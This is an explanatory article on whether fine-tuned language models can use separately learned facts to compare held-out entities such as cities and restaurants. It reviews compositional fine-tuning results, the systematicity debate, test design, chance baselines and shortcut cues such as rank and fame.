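# Facts learned one at a time and used in comparisons: how fine-tuned language models generalise to held-out entities

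## What it means to use a separately learned fact

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. It learns many facts during training, often one at a time, as when sentences about two cities appear in separate places. Many ordinary questions require two such facts, and comparisons are about the simplest of these. Researchers are studying whether a model can answer such questions when nothing in its training put the two facts together.

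Lisbon's average temperature over the year is 17.5C and London's is 11.3C. Each fact can be stated without mentioning the other city, but together they imply that Lisbon is warmer, and therefore that someone who dislikes cold should choose Lisbon for a visit. *Learning to Perform Complex Tasks through Compositional Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Bursztyn, Demeter and colleagues, 2022) uses examples of each step to train and test a model. The factual statement begins "The average temperature in Lisbon is", and the model should complete it with 17.5C. The comparison begins "Between London and Lisbon, the city with warmer weather is". The decision puts a preference ("You don't like cold weather") before a choice between the two cities.

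An entity is a thing that facts are about, such as a city, a restaurant or a person. An attribute fact gives one entity's value on one attribute, as the Lisbon sentence does for temperature. A comparison is a question about which of two entities has more or less of an attribute. For example, if v(x) is the temperature of city x, then x is warmer than y when v(x) > v(y). A decision adds the step of working out which value is wanted, such as the higher temperature for someone who dislikes cold. Comparisons and decisions are both composed forms, meaning that the answer needs two or more facts. A held-out entity is one whose attribute facts are in the training data but which appears there in no composed form. If London and Lisbon are held-out entities, the model has been trained on both temperatures but never on a comparison or decision involving either city.

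### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the positions t in the text. Training on the Lisbon sentence raises the probability of "17.5C" after "The average temperature in Lisbon is". The calculation doesn't involve London or warmth, so it doesn't directly favour "Lisbon" as the ending of the comparison with London. The adjustment might still make that ending more likely, as a by-product of how the network stores what it has learned.

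Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining, the longer first stage, uses a very large and varied body of text and gives the model its command of language and most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A model can learn facts in either stage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on the biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people. Bursztyn and colleagues started from a pretrained model and used fine-tuning to teach both the facts and the comparisons.

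Here, a fact is held in a model's weights if the model can produce it without finding it in the prompt, the text supplied with the question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this parametric memory (weights are also known as parameters) and stresses that the model gets no help from an outside knowledge base. If a prompt gives the temperatures of two cities and then asks which city is warmer, the question tests reading comprehension. If the prompt leaves out the temperatures, the model has to get them from its weights before it can compare them.

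Whether a model has to recall a fact from its weights can matter more than how difficult the calculation is. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum down. Yet it had trouble telling whether a well-known politician was born in an odd year, although it could state the birth date. The model could judge whether a number was odd, but had trouble when it had to recall the number from its weights and use it in a further step before writing it down.

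Well-known facts make poor test material. Somebody on the internet has surely written that Lisbon is warmer than London, so a model that gives the right answer may be repeating it. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that this is very hard to rule out for a model pretrained on internet text. They say a clean test must meet two conditions. The question must not appear in the training data in any equivalent form, and the same kind of question about other entities must appear there, so that the model can learn what the question means. Held-out entities meet both conditions, and invented facts make the first much easier to guarantee.

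### Repeating, rewording and combining

A model might do three different things with a stored fact, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Given the opening words of the Lisbon sentence, the model might repeat the figure that followed them in training. Recall accuracy, the share of attribute facts that a model states correctly when asked for them alone, often measures little more than this kind of repetition. A model could score perfectly by treating each sentence as a string of tokens with a fixed ending.

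A model might restate the fact in a new wording, for instance by answering "How warm is Lisbon, on average?" when training contained only a plain statement of the temperature. This still involves only one fact, but the model must be able to retrieve the figure from the city and the attribute, whatever the surrounding words.

A model might also combine the fact with another one, as it does in a comparison or a two-hop question. A two-hop question chains two facts through a bridge entity that the question doesn't name. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and must then supply the birth year of Barack's wife. Michelle is the bridge entity, and the model must identify her before it can look up her birth year. A comparison of two cities' temperatures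 names both cities, so a network could in principle look up both temperatures at the same time.

Wang and colleagues call the basic facts "atomic" and the ones that follow from them "inferred", and liken the two to axioms and theorems. The analogy is helpful but limited. Anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the theorems, but a network can give both temperatures correctly and still get the comparison wrong, because its answer to the comparison is a separate output.

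Combining facts also depends on the simpler abilities. A model may get a comparison wrong because it never learned London's temperature properly, and that error would not show whether it can compare. A right answer is also weak evidence on its own, since a guess between two cities succeeds half the time. Comparison accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the recall accuracy for the same entities.

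### Answering directly and answering after written reasoning

A model answers directly when it gives the answer without writing anything first. In written reasoning, often called chain of thought, it writes some text before answering. For example, it might write that Lisbon averages 17.5C and London averages 11.3C, then answer that Lisbon is warmer. The model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own, so by the time it answers, both temperatures are in effect part of the prompt.

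Answering directly is a different test from answering after written reasoning. With written reasoning, a model can succeed by repeating two facts in their familiar wording and then comparing the two numbers in its own text, so it never has to combine facts while they are still in the weights. When it answers directly, it has to retrieve both temperatures and compare them inside the network, within the fixed number of layers that the signal passes through before the next token.

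Wang and colleagues argue that it matters whether a model can combine facts internally, because written reasoning is not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires its core capabilities. They argue that a model that cannot do this will tend to store the same knowledge several times, and that a change to one fact will not spread to whatever follows from it. For example, correcting London's temperature in such a model might not change its direct answers about which cities are warmer than London.

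Besides laying facts out for inspection, written reasoning can help a model recall them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that it helps even with questions about a single fact, where there is nothing to break into steps. Part of the benefit came from the additional computation that extra tokens allow, regardless of their content, and part from writing down related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve. The size of the effect depends on which conditions are compared. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) took models already trained to reason and only added an instruction to think step by step. For one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, recall rose by 1.1% on one set of general-knowledge questions and 1.3% on another. So when written reasoning improves a model's comparisons, some of the gain may come from better recall of the separate temperatures, and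 finding out how much requires measuring recall with and without written reasoning.

### Two expectations about held-out entities

Suppose a model learns the temperatures of 100 cities from one sentence each, and also trains on comparisons among 30 of them. How should it handle comparisons among the other 70?

One expectation is that the model can compare any pair of cities. On this view, training on the 30 cities has taught it to fetch two values and pick the larger. Since it has values for all 100 cities, it needs no further training to compare any of the 2,415 pairs formed by the 70 held-out cities. We would expect the same of a person who had learned the same sentences by heart. It would also be efficient, because one rule would replace thousands of separately stored answers.

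The rival expectation is that the model learns to compare only the cities it saw compared. Lisbon is the right answer to most of the training questions that ask whether it or another city is warmer, so the network could attach a kind of warmth score to the name "Lisbon" without using the figure of 17.5C. These scores would fit the training comparisons. They would also let the model rank two of the 30 cities that had never appeared side by side, which would look like generalisation even though it made no use of the attribute facts. A held-out city would have no score, so the model would have to guess.

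A network could also fall between these extremes. It could use the stored temperatures for only some cities, or use them unreliably, and its accuracy would then be between chance and its accuracy on the 30. The more informative results show which conditions make a network use the stored temperatures more or less.

### The dispute over systematicity

These expectations come from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. They observed that human abilities come in related clusters. For example, anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where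 one could memorise any page without the rest.

Their explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the mind applies the same operations to whatever parts are in place. The kind of network they had in mind is a list of states with causal links between them, and the states have no such parts. Any collection of items makes a possible list, so it would be normal for a network to be able to represent only one of the two thoughts about John and the girl. They extended the argument to inference, using a comparison as their example: if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. The warmth scores described above do not meet this condition, because "warmer" would have a meaning for cities with a score and none for the rest.

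Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that vocabulary is not systematic but like a phrase book, because knowing the word for cats does not help with the word for deciduous conifers. Attribute facts are similar, since reasoning about London cannot reveal Lisbon's temperature. Systematicity becomes an issue only once the values have been learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim also differs from the present question because it is about which thoughts a mind can have. A person can understand what it would mean for Lisbon to be warmer than London without knowing whether it is.

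Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument three decades later in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" only by itself, in roughly a tenth of all training presentations. This put "jump" in much the same position as a held-out city. The best network got 1.2% right on combinations such as "jump twice". When they split the commands at random, so that every word had appeared in combinations during training, the best network got 99.8% right.

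Networks did better in other versions of the test. A network that saw the command "turn left" only in isolation reached 90.3% accuracy on combinations containing it, apparently because other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% after training on 8 combinations containing it, and to 88.4% after 32. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the original test might give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. This concern applies less to a held-out city, whose temperature is stated in the same wording as every other city's. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a different recurrent design did substantially better on the "jump" test, so the failure was not a fixed property of neural networks.

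Whether neural networks can meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge is still disputed. In 2023 Lake and Baroni claimed that a network trained on a large family of small artificial languages had done so. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) tested the best version of that network on 100 new strings, trying each with every assignment of words to meanings. The network was right every time on 51 strings and wrong every time on 25. It could learn a word meaning "repeat this eight times" but not one meaning "repeat this nine times". Its training had included no rule with an output that long.

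Goodale and Mascarenhas add that systematic behaviour would not have settled the matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might behave systematically, but they wanted an explanation of why minds always do. It is still in doubt whether language models behave systematically at all, so most experiments start by testing that. Wang and colleagues, for example, use "systematicity" for the ability to apply a rule to facts that never appeared in a composed form during training, which can be scored. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes what is probably the most useful position for interpreting such scores, which is that networks can behave systematically, as theoretical work has proved, but should be expected to have some difficulty doing so.

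## How the tests hold out entities, pairs and wordings

To test whether a model can combine facts, researchers leave some questions out of its training and ask them afterwards. A good score rules out different explanations depending on which questions they left out. The table lists four kinds of omission, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, using city temperatures and populations as the example.

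| Held out | What training contains | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Comparisons of Lisbon with Oslo and of London with Oslo | Is Lisbon or London warmer? |
| Entity | The temperatures of Lisbon and London, and comparisons among other cities only | Is Lisbon or London warmer? |
| Attribute | The temperatures and populations of all cities, and comparisons of temperature only | Does Lisbon or London have more people? |
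| Wording | Comparisons that all end "the city with warmer weather is" | Where would a visitor need a thicker coat, Lisbon or London? |

A test on held-out entities is also a test on held-out pairs, because a city that appears in no training comparison cannot be part of a trained pair. An experiment can hold out attributes or wordings independently, and can combine either with any other split.

### Held-out pairs and learned ranks

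In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with sentences comparing the areas of countries. In one run they kept a random fifth of the country pairs (4,644 of 23,220) out of the comparison sentences and tested the model on those pairs alone. Late in training, the countries' true areas were about as important for predicting the model's choices on the held-out pairs as on the trained ones.

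This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model stores each answer separately, but it doesn't show that the model looked up the two countries' areas. Each country still appeared in about 170 other pairs, enough for the model to learn where it ranks by size without learning its area in square kilometres. Chan and colleagues also note that models of this size cannot reliably learn facts about rarely mentioned entities from ordinary text, so the model probably learned much of the ordering from the comparisons themselves.

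For example, suppose five towns are labelled A to E from warmest to coldest. Training contains eight of the ten possible comparisons, leaving out B against D and C against E. A is the warmer town in all four of its comparisons, B in two of three, C and D in one of three each, and E in none of its three. A model that picks the town that was warmer in a larger share of its training comparisons will choose B over D and C over E. Both answers are right, even though training never stated a temperature.

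Even the record of wins is dispensable. Suppose training contains only neighbours: A against B, B against C, C against D and D against E. Now B, C and D have each won once and lost once, so their records are identical. But a network can still fit every trained comparison with a warmth score for each town, and the scores will then settle the untrained ones too. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, explains why training should favour such scores. Assume that the network picks the town with the higher score, and that each town must outscore its colder neighbour by at least a margin γ. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the solution with the smallest numbers. For N towns counted up from the coldest (i = 0), that solution is

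s_i = γ(i − (N − 1)/2).

With five towns and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. B and D never appeared together in training, yet their scores differ by 2, twice the margin between neighbours.

Singh trained small one-layer transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 and 20 items. The models' internal representations of the items lined up by rank. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on this line and its true rank was 0.96. The models could compare items far apart on the list, and their confidence grew with the distance. This ability faded as training continued, and the measurements come from when the score on unseen pairs was highest, so they show the models' best performance. The items had no attribute values, however, so the models could only have used rank.

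Tests need to account for the items at the ends of a list, because a model can get most untrained pairs right just by knowing which items those are. On the five-town list with only neighbours in training, six pairs are untrained, and all of them except B against D include A or E. A model that had learned only that A always wins and E always loses, and guessed at B against D, would average 92% on these pairs. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with seven items when the order changed each time and the model had to read it from the prompt. The model beat chance on untrained pairs only if they included an end item, and Geerts and colleagues point out that it could do this by knowing which items were at the ends, without inferring the order. When the order was fixed throughout training,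 so that the network could store it in its weights, the model beat chance however far apart the two items were.

Biologists have run into the same problem when predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested baselines that used only the ratio of positive to negative examples for each drug or protein. These baselines matched leading models on conventional tests, but performed close to chance when the test had about as many positive as negative examples for each drug and each protein. A test of comparisons cannot be fully balanced in this way, because the warmest town is the warmer one in every pair that includes it.

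### Held-out entities

When an entity is held out, the training data has no comparisons involving it. A model that beats chance on that entity must be using the attribute facts, unless some other cue reveals the answer. Bursztyn and colleagues kept 70% of their cities and restaurants out of every training comparison and decision, and Allen-Zhu and Li held out half of their invented people in a similar way.

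Pairs with one familiar and one held-out entity fall in between. *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, a 2025 study of small transformers, trains on the attribute values of every entity but draws its training comparisons from a random 90% of the entities. It then sorts the test questions into three pools, in which the entities are all familiar, all held out, or a mix of the two. Researchers who predict interactions between proteins divide their test pairs in the same way. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that separates test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training pairs.

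Mixed pairs need a separate score because a model can often get them right using only what it learned about the familiar entity. Suppose a model has learned from comparisons that one town is warmer than a fraction u of all towns, but has no information about the held-out town it is paired with. Its best guess is right with probability u or 1 − u, whichever is larger, and this averages 3/4 if u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model could therefore score 75% on mixed pairs without using any attribute facts, and pooling them with fully held-out pairs would make it look as if it had used some.

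Held-out entities can also resemble trained ones. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that a model can estimate an unseen protein's record from proteins with similar sequences. Similarly, if a language model has learned from training comparisons that Stockholm and Helsinki are cold, and from pretraining that Oslo is nearby, it could predict that Oslo is cold whether or not it learned the sentence giving Oslo's temperature.

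### Held-out attributes and wordings

A model might pass a test on held-out cities with a procedure that works only for temperature. To check, researchers can train it on every city's population but only on comparisons of temperature, then ask it to compare populations. Singh also examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a released language model, and found that it ordered digits, months and words for size along nearly perpendicular internal directions. A model with no shared direction for "more" might have to learn each kind of comparison separately, which could make this test harder, but Singh did not test whether these directions affect the model's answers.

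Success on a held-out attribute would be strong evidence of a general ability to compare. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the training data would not contain the same kind of question about other entities, which is one of Allen-Zhu and Li's conditions for a clean test. The model might be able to recall both populations but not have learned that the question requires comparing them.

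Bursztyn and colleagues used a milder holdout. They left decisions about one attribute out of training but kept comparisons on both, so a good score shows that a model can apply a preference to an attribute it has already learned to compare. They also averaged the results over decisions on both attributes. A model with no transfer could score 95% on decisions about the trained attribute, guess on the other, and average 72.5%, which could be mistaken for partial transfer.

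Experiments on comparison often use the same sentence patterns in training and testing. The comparison sentences that Chan and colleagues added to their training text match the test questions exactly. Bursztyn and colleagues used two phrasings for each comparison and eight for each decision, but reused them in the test. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether the model could answer the same question if it were worded differently.

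*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), which teaches models invented pairs of countries and capitals, counts a wording as held out only if that form of request appears in neither of the two training stages. This must be true for both the model under test and the control model. If the condition did not apply to the control, a difference between the two models might only reflect one of them having been trained on the wording. For a model pretrained on internet text, the definition can cover only the researchers' own training, since pretraining will already have included most ordinary ways of asking a question.

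### Values, order, gaps and fame

Invented values keep pretraining from supplying the answers. Bursztyn and colleagues generated each restaurant's distance from a hypothetical location at random, though they took the prices from Yelp, a review site. Random values also keep the model from inferring an entity's value from similar entities, because two restaurants on the same street can have quite different distances. When the values are real, a useful control is a second model trained on the same comparisons without the attribute facts. Whatever it scores on held-out entities must come from something other than those facts.

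If the right answer came first in most training questions, a model could learn to repeat the first name. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore swapped the two names with a 50% chance, so that position did not predict the answer on average. Asking every test question in both orders is more informative, because it shows how the model handled each pair. Chan and colleagues sort pairs into those where the model always picks the first name, always picks the second, is right both times or is wrong both times. When asked who was born more recently, the released model OLMo-2 32B, at one point in its pretraining, picked the second-named person in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. It was right in both orders for 19.5%. Its accuracy works out at about 56%, but a model with a weak grasp of every birth year could have the same accuracy.

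*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 prompts for each pair. Three wordings ask for the higher value and three for the lower, and each wording is used with the entities in both orders. Asking for both the higher and the lower value reveals a model that always names the same entity, because it will be right on exactly half of the prompts.

Researchers often require a minimum gap between the two values, so that the right answer is clear. Bursztyn and colleagues set it at 10C for temperature, 2.5 million people for population, one dollar sign for price and 3 miles for distance. Their running example, London and Lisbon, falls short of this minimum because the cities are only 6.2C apart. A large gap makes the test easier, because a model that can only sort cities into warm and cold will get many of the pairs right. Lehmann and colleagues instead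 matched each entity with one partner from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, which gives a mix of close and clear cases. Scores broken down by gap are better still, because confidence grows with distance even in models that have learned only rank.

Fame is the hardest cue to remove from real data because it so often gives the right answer. Chan and colleagues found that larger countries tend to be mentioned more in a pretraining corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 between area and number of mentions, both on logarithmic scales. A model that chose the more familiar name would do well overall, but it would wrongly choose France as larger than Brazil, because France has about three times as many mentions despite being much smaller. People use this cue too, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer call it the recognition heuristic in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. Someone who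 has heard of only one of two cities infers that it is the bigger one.

To separate the effect of popularity from that of knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions. They labelled each question by whether the more popular entity was the right answer, whether the right answer came first, whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own figures for the two entities ranked them correctly. These four yes-or-no labels make 16 groups, and the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest. In the remaining questions, the more popular entity is the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the other labels are, so a model that always chose the more popular entity would score 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the balancing covers only the cues they measured.

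Invented entities are all unfamiliar to the model at first, but a restaurant whose facts appear twenty times in training will become more familiar than one whose facts appear twice. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* avoids this imbalance by showing every target fact about eleven times.

### Scoring and chance

Guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy if the scoring forces a choice between them. Chan and colleagues force a choice by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two names at the first token where they differ. For the United States and the United Kingdom, these tokens are "States" and "Kingdom". The model cannot abstain or name a third country.

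Bursztyn and colleagues scored their models differently. They generated the model's top five predictions and gave a point if the right answer was more likely than the wrong candidate. A model that names neither candidate gets no points, so its score can be far below 50%. Their models that were trained on no comparisons or decisions scored between 0.00 and 0.27. The model that scored 0.00 was fine-tuned only on attribute facts and tested on comparisons between restaurants. Guessing between the two restaurants would have given a score of about 0.50, so this model was almost certainly not naming them. It had not learned the form of the answer, so its score doesn't show whether it could compare restaurants.

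Lehmann and colleagues remove invalid answers before scoring, which can change a result greatly. If a model names one of the two candidates in 40% of cases and is right in 60% of those, it scores 60% when invalid answers are removed and 24% when they count as wrong. A comparison score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of valid answers.

The chance baseline for yes-or-no questions can also be above 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether one person was born in a later month than another. Two people share a birth month one time in twelve, and the answer is then no. With n equally likely values, a model that always answers no is right with probability (1 + 1/n)/2. This is 54.2% for 12 months and 50.5% for a ranking of 100 university subjects, which are the baselines they give.

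### The accuracy to expect from imperfect recall

A model that compared perfectly would still make mistakes if it had not learned all the facts. Suppose it has learned the temperatures of 63 out of 70 held-out cities, so its recall accuracy r is 0.9. Of the 2,415 possible pairs, 1,953 consist of two cities whose temperatures it has learned, and it gets all of these right. It guesses on the other 462 and gets half of them right, so its comparison accuracy is 90.4%.

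In general, if errors of recall are independent, the model knows both values with probability r² and guesses otherwise. The accuracy to expect is

r² + (1 − r²)/2.

This gives 0.905 for r = 0.9 and about 0.98 for r = 0.98. If chance is c instead of one half, the last term becomes (1 − r²)c.

Allen-Zhu and Li check a calculation of this kind against models that write out the facts before answering. One model had to subtract one person's birth month from another's. It wrote each month correctly 78.1% of the time, and a guess would be right 8.3% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 64.2%. The observed accuracy was 61.5%, so nearly all of this model's errors came from recall when it wrote out the facts first.

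The formula is slightly too strict for comparisons, because a model that knows only one of the two values can do better than guess. If it knows that a city is among the warmest on the list, it should choose that city whatever the other one is. By the same reasoning as for mixed pairs, one known value is worth 75% on average. The expected accuracy then rises to

r² + 2r(1 − r)(3/4) + (1 − r)²/2 = (1 + r)/2,

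or 0.95 for r = 0.9. A minimum gap helps further. If every pair differs by at least 10C, any city within 10C of the warmest on the list can only be facing a colder one. There is a trace of this in Allen-Zhu and Li's results. When one of their models wrote the right month 63.6% of the time, the simple formula predicts 72.7% for comparing two months, and the model scored 75.5%.

The gap between the expected and the observed accuracy measures how often a model fails to use facts it has. Suppose the model uses both values in a fraction q of the pairs where it knows them and guesses on the rest. If its recall is r, its accuracy a will be 1/2 + qr²/2, so q = (2a − 1)/r². A model with 98% recall and 60% accuracy on comparisons is therefore using its facts in about 21% of the pairs where it could. Shortcuts distort this estimate. For example, if fame raises the observed accuracy, the gap shrinks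 and the model appears to use its facts more often than it does.

Recall accuracy usually counts a near miss as an error, even when the model knows enough to make the comparison. For example, a model that puts Lisbon at 17C instead of 17.5C can still rank it above London. Lehmann and colleagues instead ask the model for both values and use them to rank the two entities. They then count how often this ranking is correct and how often the model's direct choice agrees with it. This method doesn't assume that errors are independent, and it counts approximate knowledge. However, the model must be able to state the values when asked, and it may do so with one wording but not another.

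## Fine-tuning experiments with cities and restaurants

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a language model can compare entities after learning about each one separately. They fine-tuned versions of one model on different mixtures of facts, comparisons and decisions, and tested every version on held-out entities. The best version for cities got 96% of comparisons right, but the model could have known most of those answers from pretraining alone. The best version for restaurants, where pretraining was no help, got 75% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

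### The training data

The city data covers 347 well-known cities, with average temperatures from Wikipedia and populations from a public database. The restaurant data covers 240 Toronto restaurants sampled at random from Yelp, each with a price level and a distance from a hypothetical location. Each entity has two attribute facts, which makes 694 for cities and 480 for restaurants, and each fact has only one wording.

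Versions of the model that train on attribute facts use the facts about every entity, but the training comparisons and decisions involve only 30% of the entities, or about 104 cities and 72 restaurants. These form roughly 1,970 city pairs and 2,320 restaurant pairs that meet the minimum gaps in value. The test pairs come from the other 243 cities and 168 restaurants.

Each pair yields eight comparisons, from two attributes, two directions (such as warmer and colder) and two wordings. One wording names the attribute ("the city with higher average temperature") and the other is less direct ("the city with warmer weather"). Each pair also yields 32 decisions, from four preferences, each worded in eight ways. The preference can be positive or negative ("You like warmer weather" or "You don't like cold weather"), it can belong to "you" or "someone", and the recommendation can be plain or hypothetical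 ("If I were you, I would visit"). Bursztyn and colleagues used only enough decisions to match the total number of tokens in the comparisons.

The method, compositional fine-tuning, breaks a complex task into simpler ones and trains the model on those first. The first phase covers the attribute facts, and the second covers the comparisons and decisions, shuffled together. A held-out restaurant's price and distance therefore appear only in the first phase, and the model has to retain them while it trains on questions about other restaurants.

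The model was Curie, the largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune at the time. Bursztyn and colleagues put it at 13 billion weights, but OpenAI had not published its size. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated about 6.7 billion by comparing Curie's scores on standard tests with those of GPT-3 models of known size.

The three kinds of training can be combined in eight ways, including using none of them. Bursztyn and colleagues tested each combination on 1,600 comparisons and 6,400 decisions, with 200 examples of every wording. The ± figures in the tables below appear to be the spread across wordings.

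### Cities

| Fine-tuned on | Score on comparisons | Score on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| Facts | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.27 ± 0.15 |
| Comparisons | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| Decisions | 0.74 ± 0.16 | 0.89 ± 0.04 |
| Facts and comparisons | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.18 |
| Facts and decisions | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Comparisons and decisions | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
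| Facts, comparisons and decisions | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |

The first two versions were not fine-tuned on either kind of question, and they score far below 0.50 because answers that name neither city get no points.

The version trained only on comparisons is the most informative. Its fine-tuning data contained no temperatures or populations, yet it got 90% of the comparisons between held-out cities right, so it must have used what it had learned about those cities in pretraining. The comparisons among the other 104 cities taught it what the question meant, which let it answer the same question about cities it had never seen compared.

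Adding the attribute facts raised the score from 0.90 to 0.95. This halved the errors, but the facts from fine-tuning account for only a small part of the score. Curie could have reached 0.90 without having stored each city's temperature and population, by estimating temperature from the city's country and population from how often its name appeared in pretraining.

Training on comparisons may be necessary even when a model has the relevant knowledge. Chan and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 7B, a released model about as large as EleutherAI's estimate for Curie, through its pretraining on ordinary text. The model never learned to compare countries by area and kept choosing by the order of the names instead. Curie's fine-tuning data included about 15,800 comparisons of cities in a few fixed wordings, which is much more concentrated training on comparisons than ordinary text provides.

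Training on decisions improved comparisons more than training on comparisons improved decisions. The version trained only on decisions scored 0.74 on comparisons, while the version trained only on comparisons scored 0.54 on decisions. A decision requires interpreting a preference as well as making a comparison, and training on comparisons gives no practice in interpreting preferences. The 0.54 score had a spread of 0.17, so that version did much better with some wordings than with others.

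Training on comparisons made little difference to decisions about cities. The score was 0.89 with decisions alone and 0.88 with comparisons added. With the attribute facts included, adding comparisons raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95.

### Restaurants

| Fine-tuned on | Score on comparisons | Score on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Facts | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
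| Comparisons | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| Decisions | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Facts and comparisons | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.54 ± 0.10 |
| Facts and decisions | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.04 |
| Comparisons and decisions | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.10 |
| Facts, comparisons and decisions | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |

Without the attribute facts, the model scored at chance, between 0.50 and 0.53, whether it was trained on comparisons, decisions or both. These versions had learned to name one of the two restaurants, but had no useful information about which one. Their scores rule out help from pretraining and the restaurants' names, so any higher score on the held-out restaurants must come from the attribute facts.

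Adding the facts to the comparisons raised the comparison score from 0.52 to 0.66. Adding them to both comparisons and decisions raised the comparison score from 0.53 to 0.75 and the decision score from 0.53 to 0.74. The model had learned each of these restaurants' prices and distances from separate sentences, and no comparison or decision in training had mentioned the restaurants. It could still sometimes use the facts when answering directly.

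The version trained on facts and decisions did much worse, scoring 0.55 on decisions, only three points above the version that had no facts. It had learned the values for the 72 training restaurants and was trained on thousands of correct choices, which in principle was enough to infer that the answers depended on price and distance. But it could also have learned only which of the 72 restaurants were cheap or close, which would not help with the other 168.

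It isn't obvious why the comparisons helped, since they could have led to the same shortcut. Their wording may be one reason. A comparison that asks for the higher average temperature repeats words from the attribute facts, which might make it easier for the model to learn to connect the question to the stored figure. A decision that mentions only a dislike of cold weather shares fewer words with those facts. Bursztyn and colleagues could have tested this by training separate versions on the direct and indirect wordings, but they did not.

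The paper describes the gains in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. Adding facts raised the decision score from 0.53 to 0.74, which is 21 percentage points, or 40% of 0.53. Adding comparisons raised it from 0.55 to 0.74, which is 19 points, or 35%. The 32% given for restaurants in the paper's introduction is the increase from 0.56 to 0.74.

That last figure comes from a control for the amount of data. The version with all three kinds of training had almost twice as much data as the version with only facts and decisions. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore gave the latter more decisions until both had about 581,000 tokens. The extra decisions raised its score from 0.55 to 0.56. For cities, the same control raised the score from 0.92 to 0.93, still slightly below the 0.95 of the version also trained on comparisons. So the benefit of training on comparisons did not come from having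 more data.

The improvement on comparisons had no such control. The comparison score rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when decisions were added to the facts and comparisons, which Bursztyn and colleagues take as a sign that each task helps the model learn the other. But the decisions also doubled the data in the second phase, and more comparisons might have helped as much.

### Decisions about an untrained attribute

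If a model has learned to apply a preference to a comparison, it shouldn't need training on every attribute. The table gives scores for versions trained on decisions about only one attribute, with the scores averaged over decisions about both attributes.

| Decisions in training | Score on all decisions | Score after adding 12 statements about negative preferences |
|---|---|---|
| City population only | 0.84 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
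| City temperature only | 0.88 ± 0.12 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Restaurant distance only | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.05 |
| Restaurant price only | 0.67 ± 0.17 | 0.69 ± 0.16 |

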